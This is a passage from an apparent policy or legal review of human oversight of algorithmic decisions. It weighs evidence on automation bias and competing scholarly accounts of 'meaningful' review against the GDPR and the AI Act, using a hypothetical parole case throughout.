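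The review describes a study of 62 judges who were equally free to depart from an algorithm's score. A minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. They seem to have made good use of details that the algorithm didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

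A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 74 studies on tasks outside the courts, from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better.

These findings are a problem for human review as a protection against error. The experiments suggest that reviewers lower accuracy when the software is more accurate than they are, and organisations usually buy software because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff. If software is right in 90% of cases and a clerk in 70%, a bank that has the clerk review the software's decisions may end up with 80%.

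In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the average is too pessimistic. They re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Participants therefore had little chance to discover when the AI was unreliable.

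Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people and algorithms working together with that of the better of the two alone, measuring the difference in standard deviations. When participants got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse, at −0.31. When they got both, the estimate was +0.30, but the plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48 included no benefit. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about those studies might explain the difference.

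### Explanations, deciding first, training and accountability

Regulators often recommend explanations, but studies have found mixed effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A clerk could easily check an explanation that a score fell because of an unpaid debt by looking up the debt, but would have nothing against which to check an explanation that the applicant's spending resembles that of people who defaulted. In other studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

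Having people decide before they see the output, as in the Dutch authority's check, works better in many short experiments, but it does not always reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which three methods of making people think first all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. That task is more like assessments with RisCanvi than the tasks in most of the experiments where deciding first succeeded.

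*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier findings that the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a bank introduced such a method without reducing its clerks' daily quota, they would have a good reason to type in any first answer and move on.

The evidence on training is older. Green cites a 2010 review of automation research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. A slide about automation bias in an induction course therefore seems unlikely to do much to reduce it, yet that may be all some organisations provide to meet the AI Act's requirement. Berger's results give some reason to expect more from practice with feedback.

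None of these experiments tested whether reviewers do better when they have to answer for their decisions. The effect probably depends on whom they answer to. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre were unwilling to challenge company guidelines because they felt responsible to their employers. More accountability to employers could make them less likely to resist a profitable but discriminatory recommendation.

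### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including the GDPR, and argues that they have two flaws.

The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, fail to act when a system misses something, and often override the software in the wrong cases. Evidence of undue distrust therefore supports Green's argument as much as evidence of undue trust does, since a reviewer who rejects good advice also fails to improve the decision.

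The second flaw is that the policies make bad tools look acceptable. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score, when sentencing. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to address those problems. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it doesn't affect sentences. If it does, it has to be good enough for that use, and judicial discretion doesn't improve its quality.

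Green adds that oversight shifts blame to the reviewer, as respondents to the Dutch consultation also argued. An agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than its staff and, when something goes wrong, blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

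The experiments mostly bear on the first flaw. The Joint Research Centre's results support Green, because professionals who knew about the bias did not prevent it. So does the average result of the 74 studies. But some judges outperformed the algorithm, and in a child welfare evaluation cited by Green, staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Both findings count against any claim that people can't correct algorithms at all.

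Experiments on individual reviewers cannot establish the second flaw, which concerns what agencies and courts do. The evidence for it comes from cases and fieldwork. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), for instance, judges at pretrial hearings selectively invoked scores to justify punitive decisions. Green also overstates the EU's 2018 guidelines by interpreting them to mean that decisions count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Under the guidelines, a reviewer can have real influence without disagreeing.

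### Poor reviewers or poor conditions

The obvious reply to Green is that most of these people never had a fair chance. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options reviewers have, what data they see and whether they have enough time. Participants in a typical online experiment get a few facts about a stranger, have no practice and can't investigate further. Berger and colleagues cite researchers who say that some experiments provide too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. Poor results in such a task are weak evidence of how well a probation officer can judge someone they have known for a year.

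The feedback results are the best evidence for this reply, though they are only correlations. The bank in the example would find it hard to provide feedback. It could do so on planted test cases, but in real cases it would learn the right answer years later or never, and Berger's team warns that people learn badly when feedback is late or unreliable.

The Wisconsin trial fits the reply less easily. The judge held a hearing, had full authority and decided real cases, yet the score brought no measurable gain. But the PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge, so the judge may have had little to gain from it. These results count more against the tool than against human reviewers. They also support Green's demand for evidence before an agency adopts a tool, since the county could not have learned this without a trial.

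The two sides may disagree more about what organisations will pay for than about psychology. If reviewers need ten minutes per file, regular feedback and an explanation they can check, a bank that gives them two minutes and only a score will get the results that Green describes. A bank could test this by giving randomly chosen reviewers the better conditions and planting the same errors in everyone's files. None of the experiments in this section did that with working reviewers.

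## Competing accounts of meaningful oversight

Experiments can show whether reviewers correct an algorithm's mistakes, but not what makes a review meaningful. Scholars have proposed at least six criteria, which differ largely because the scholars expect reviewers to do different jobs.

A hypothetical case shows how much the criteria differ. A parole officer has eight minutes per file to decide whether to release a prisoner early. Software rates one prisoner as very likely to reoffend but gives no reasons. The officer could override the score by writing a justification, but agrees with it and refuses parole. The prisoner's file is 60 pages long and contains two points in his favour: a laboratory has withdrawn a positive drug test that raised his score, and he committed all his burglaries with an older brother who has since died. Nobody knows whether the officer noticed either point.

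### The officer's position

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system "quasi-automation" when a human rubber-stamps its decisions. Wagner suggests seven criteria for recognising it: the time reviewers have, their qualifications, their liability, the support they get, whether they have to adapt to the system, the information they can see, and whether they have the authority to change decisions and regularly use it.

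The parole officer has the authority, but would have to read seven and a half pages a minute and can't see why the score is high. By Wagner's criteria, the refusal is probably quasi-automated. More time and an explanation of the score would do most to change that, although Wagner doesn't say how many criteria a system can fail before it counts as quasi-automated.

Under the liability criterion, more liability for the reviewer makes quasi-automation more likely, because an organisation may employ someone mainly to take the blame. Wagner's example is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. The driver can do little in a sudden emergency but is still liable for the crash.

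This gap between responsibility and power is a good reason to look at working conditions. Wagner would apply the rules on automated decisions to quasi-automation too, and points to EU aviation law as a model for treating staff more fairly. That law promotes a culture in which staff are not punished for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence is not tolerated.

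The criterion about regular disagreement is harder to defend, since reviewers may also disagree very rarely because the score is accurate.

Wagner's example of passenger screening also shows why it matters which reviewer one looks at. Based on conversations with people who knew the field, Wagner thought it highly unlikely that border police would ignore a lead from the software. But according to European Commission figures, staff at the Passenger Information Units, who review the hits first, dropped about four out of five. Both could be right, since a process can include a meaningful review followed by one that is only nominal.

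Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The officer must be able to make a real difference. This condition is met if the prison service acts on overrides. If it ignored them, the override button would be what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
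- **Epistemic access.** The officer must know enough to recognise a risk and reduce it. Here that includes the risk of keeping someone in prison unnecessarily. The officer probably doesn't know enough, because nothing on the screen connects the high score to the withdrawn drug test.
- **Self-control.** The officer must be able to choose an action and carry it out. Someone too tired to concentrate may not be.
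- **Fitting intentions.** The officer must want to do the job properly. An officer who agrees only to avoid paperwork doesn't.

The review therefore probably fails, mainly on the second condition. Showing officers the reasons for the score would help, and so would training in which they encounter the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also warn that having to report an override can deter reviewers, as seems to have happened in the Polish employment offices. This is a particular danger here because it's hard to argue against a score given without reasons.

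This account usefully connects oversight to blame. Sterz and colleagues require all of the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If the officer couldn't have known that the drug test affected the score, the prison service can't fairly hold the officer responsible for missing it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. This fits the theory, but it shows how people perceive their part in an accident, not who is responsible.

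Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge is enough for an overseer, because they say it depends on the context. A prison service might find out only by testing whether its officers catch mistakes. The four conditions would then help it understand a bad result, but it couldn't use them to determine in advance whether eight minutes was enough.

Intentions are even harder to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

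### What the prisoner can expect

An officer could meet all four conditions without considering what is particular about this prisoner. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses individual justice, the idea that people deserve an assessment of their own case. A model can't fully provide this, even if it treats similar people similarly, because it generalises about everyone with the same recorded features. Two prisoners with the same age, convictions and drug tests get the same score, even if only one of them has lost the brother he always offended with.

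More data would make the groups smaller, but the model would still generalise. A person can notice a fact that the model has no field for and decide how much it matters. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, Binns later argued that Article 22(1) of the GDPR arguably implies this division of labour, in which algorithms find patterns across many cases and human reviewers attend to individual circumstances.

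By this criterion, the refusal could be a proper decision even though the officer agreed with the score, if the officer thought about the brother's death and still considered the prisoner dangerous. A short note about the circumstances the officer considered would be useful evidence. Time to read the file would matter more than an explanation of the score.

But people may not judge each case individually either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees that use a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If the officer reacts mainly to the prisoner's offence and criminal record, the review is something like a second algorithm, and perhaps a less consistent one.

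This weakens the argument for individual justice but doesn't defeat it. A simple model can predict most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few in which an unusual fact changed the result, and a human is most useful in those cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also points out that people may prefer individualised justice because they find it more legitimate, and that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal.

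The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach offers a reason for human deliberation that doesn't depend on unusual facts. Where society already treats some groups unjustly, an algorithm alone lacks a model nuanced enough to tell which cases are relevantly similar. For example, two prisoners with five arrests each may not be relevantly similar if the police patrol one man's neighbourhood far more heavily than the other's.

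The withdrawn drug test is a different kind of problem because the prisoner may be better placed than any officer to point it out. Almada (2019) argues in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that protecting people properly requires a way to contest solely automated decisions, and that designers have to plan for this at every stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's minimum requirement that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention".

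That the officer spent only eight minutes matters little here, because even an hour of careful reading would not give the prisoner the reasons for the score or a chance to answer them. Contestability would require the prison service to tell him that it used a score and that the drug test raised it, and to give him access to someone who could change the decision. If the service did this, a hasty first review might be acceptable.

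Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than either a right to human intervention or a general objection to the result. Someone has to respond to the prisoner's argument, so it wouldn't be enough for a second officer to privately reread the file and confirm the refusal.

People may also need help to challenge an automated decision. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, researchers asked 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They wanted cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in challenging it, and a proper allocation of responsibility. Prisoners probably need such support even more, since it is harder for them to gather evidence or find a lawyer.

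The obvious weakness of contestability is that many people never complain. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey in which 245 users didn't appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response. Almada includes third parties, which helps a little because a prisoners' charity could act for someone who can't.

### Looking beyond a single decision

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader theory of "meaningful human control" in 2018, with autonomous weapons as a main example. The first of its two conditions, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including its staff and rules, to respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and be able to bear moral responsibility for its effects.

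One could test tracking in the parole case by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the decision changes. If the laboratory withdraws the drug test and this makes no difference to the score or to the officer, the system doesn't track a reason that it should. Tracing is also doubtful, because the officer doesn't understand the score and the developer may know nothing about parole. The prison service could improve both tracking and tracing by updating scores when records change and by appointing a manager who knows the tool's error rates and can take it out of use.

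This theory explains how people can control a system without approving every output, which is useful where nobody could act quickly enough. But it doesn't guarantee the prisoner a review, because a well-designed system might meet both conditions without anyone opening his file. The theory also needs a separate account of which reasons are relevant, since a parole system could respond perfectly to a minister's wish to avoid bad headlines and still be unjust.

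Lazcoz and de Hert also look beyond the single decision, but for a more practical reason. They argue that nobody can tell from one decision whether a reviewer suffers from automation bias, so an organisation has to examine its reviewers' behaviour across many cases, using a data protection impact assessment that it keeps up to date. The assessment should include incentives, because reviewers are unlikely to look closely if doing so is more burdensome than the decision seems to justify.

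By this standard, the refusal alone doesn't settle the matter. The prison service must show that its officers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate decisions, and it fails if it has no evidence. Results from test files with planted errors could provide that evidence. If the evidence shows that the reviews are not meaningful, the service must redesign them. If no redesign works, the decisions are solely automated, and the service needs a legal exception to continue.

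Levitina would add criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character, and would have the organisation continuously check that reviewers meet them. Moral character resembles the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require, and is about as hard to verify.

This approach doesn't depend on complaints. However, impact assessments are mainly self-assessments, as Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge. A service may also have a respectable overall record if officers properly review 95 out of 100 prisoners' files, but the other five prisoners have still had no proper review.

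Lazcoz and de Hert are also only partly right about single decisions. A single decision can show that a review was empty, even though it can't show that the reviewer is free from bias. If the computer log shows that the officer had the file open for ten seconds, the prisoner shouldn't need statistics about anyone else to prove it. A sensible rule would therefore let the organisation rely on its overall record unless there is evidence that it failed in the particular case.

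### Whether the law draws the right line

Palmiotto objects to the legal distinction between automated and assisted decisions, arguing from research on migration and asylum that software usually takes over parts of a decision without replacing the human. Palmiotto would instead classify what the software does, then ask which fundamental rights and sector-specific laws are affected.

Suppose the parole software also gives officers eight minutes for each file with a high score and 40 for each file with a low one. An officer might use the time conscientiously and write an honest decision, but the software would already have disadvantaged a prisoner with a high score, much as the Home Office's visa tool subjected some applicants to more scrutiny than others. Asking who made the final decision would not reveal this disadvantage.

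Palmiotto is right about such cases, but courts still need to know when a particular safeguard applies. A prison service can't reasonably offer a hearing every time software sorts a list alphabetically. The proposed taxonomy could help by matching safeguards to uses, but legislators would have to write many of those safeguards sector by sector. Until they do, removing the distinction between solely automated and other decisions would risk losing the one clear prohibition. It seems better to keep that prohibition and add protection for people affected by decisions that software shapes but does not make.

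### Better decisions or a fair procedure

The question of whether a review has to improve decisions underlies these disagreements. Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, whereas the EDPS defines them separately. *Don't blame me* suggests that the answer depends on the purpose of the oversight. If the aim is only better performance, it may matter less whether the overseer understands the situation or contributes causally to the result.

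Suppose a prison service tests careful review by its officers on 1,000 decisions. The score alone gets 150 wrong. The officers correct 30 of those mistakes but introduce 30 new ones, so 150 decisions are still wrong. If only results matter, the service should probably drop the review and spend the money on rehabilitation. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works suggests the same conclusion.

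The prisoner could reply that the state shouldn't keep him in prison without listening to him and answering him. This argument is persuasive even if the answer is usually no, because he learns the reason, can correct his record and knows what to work on before his next application. Convention 108+ rests partly on a similar idea, since it makes a hearing part of the right itself.

But this argument supports a hearing much better than a private check. If an officer reads the file alone, never contacts the prisoner and improves no decisions on average, it is hard to say what the prisoner has gained. It may matter that a person takes responsibility for keeping him in prison, but an officer with eight minutes and an unexplained score can't take much responsibility.

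The case is harder if reviews make decisions worse. Suppose the officers introduce 60 new mistakes and correct only 30, raising the total to 180. Some of the additional mistakes keep other prisoners in prison unnecessarily, and others may lead to new victims. The service could keep the hearing but let officers change the result only for limited reasons, such as factual errors or circumstances that the model doesn't include. This would follow the division of labour that Binns describes, and the service would have to test whether it reduced mistakes.

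The accountability approach has a problem when a score is very accurate. Lazcoz and de Hert treat intervention as meaningless if it doesn't contribute to fairer or more accurate decisions, or if reviewers routinely apply the software's output. If a score became so accurate that careful officers could no longer improve on it, their decisions would, on a strict reading, count as solely automated, and the service might have to stop using the score. Judging meaningfulness by the officers' conduct alone would avoid this odd result.

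A good outcome does not excuse an empty review. Suppose the officer clicked "agree" without opening the file, and a thorough review later reached the same result. The click was still wrong, because the officer would have confirmed a mistaken score in the same way. Sterz and colleagues start from results, but they would presumably agree, because their conditions concern what the overseer knows, intends and can do, and an officer who was merely lucky doesn't meet them.

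Article 22 also concerns what a decision was based on, not whether it was correct. A later review might still reasonably affect the remedy, as a court could find the first decision unlawful but see no reason to order the prisoner's release.

### The closest legal texts

None of the legal texts adopts any of these theories in full, but guidance sometimes draws on the scholarship. For example, the Dutch authority's draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (AP, 2025), quotes Lazcoz and de Hert on the difficulty of defining "meaningful".

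| Account | Closest text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions (Wagner) | 2018 EU guidelines on automated decisions | The guidelines don't treat rare disagreement as a sign of an empty review |
| Four conditions for effectiveness (Sterz and colleagues) | Articles 14 and 26, AI Act | The Act says little about the overseer's intentions |
| Individual justice (Binns) | Article 22(1), GDPR | The article doesn't say that the human must consider individual circumstances |
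| Contestability (Almada) | Article 22(3), GDPR | The right applies only to some solely automated decisions |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | The 2022 judgment on passenger records | The judgment also requires a person to review every hit |
| Accountability (Lazcoz and de Hert) | Articles 5(2) and 35, GDPR | An impact assessment doesn't have to prove that reviewers improve decisions |
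| Fundamental rights analysis (Palmiotto) | Article 86, AI Act | The article gives a right to an explanation, not to a new decision |

The ruling on passenger records matches tracking and tracing least closely. The Court of Justice excluded software that changes its own criteria without human review, which kept the screening tied to reasons that people had chosen. This resembles tracking. The Court also required the reviews to be documented, which helps with tracing but doesn't ensure that any one person understands the whole system.

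Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with Article 14. They found that the powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and that the requirements to understand it correspond to epistemic access. They also noted that Article 14(4) covers interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The parole officer could therefore know what a high score means without knowing that it rests on a withdrawn drug test.
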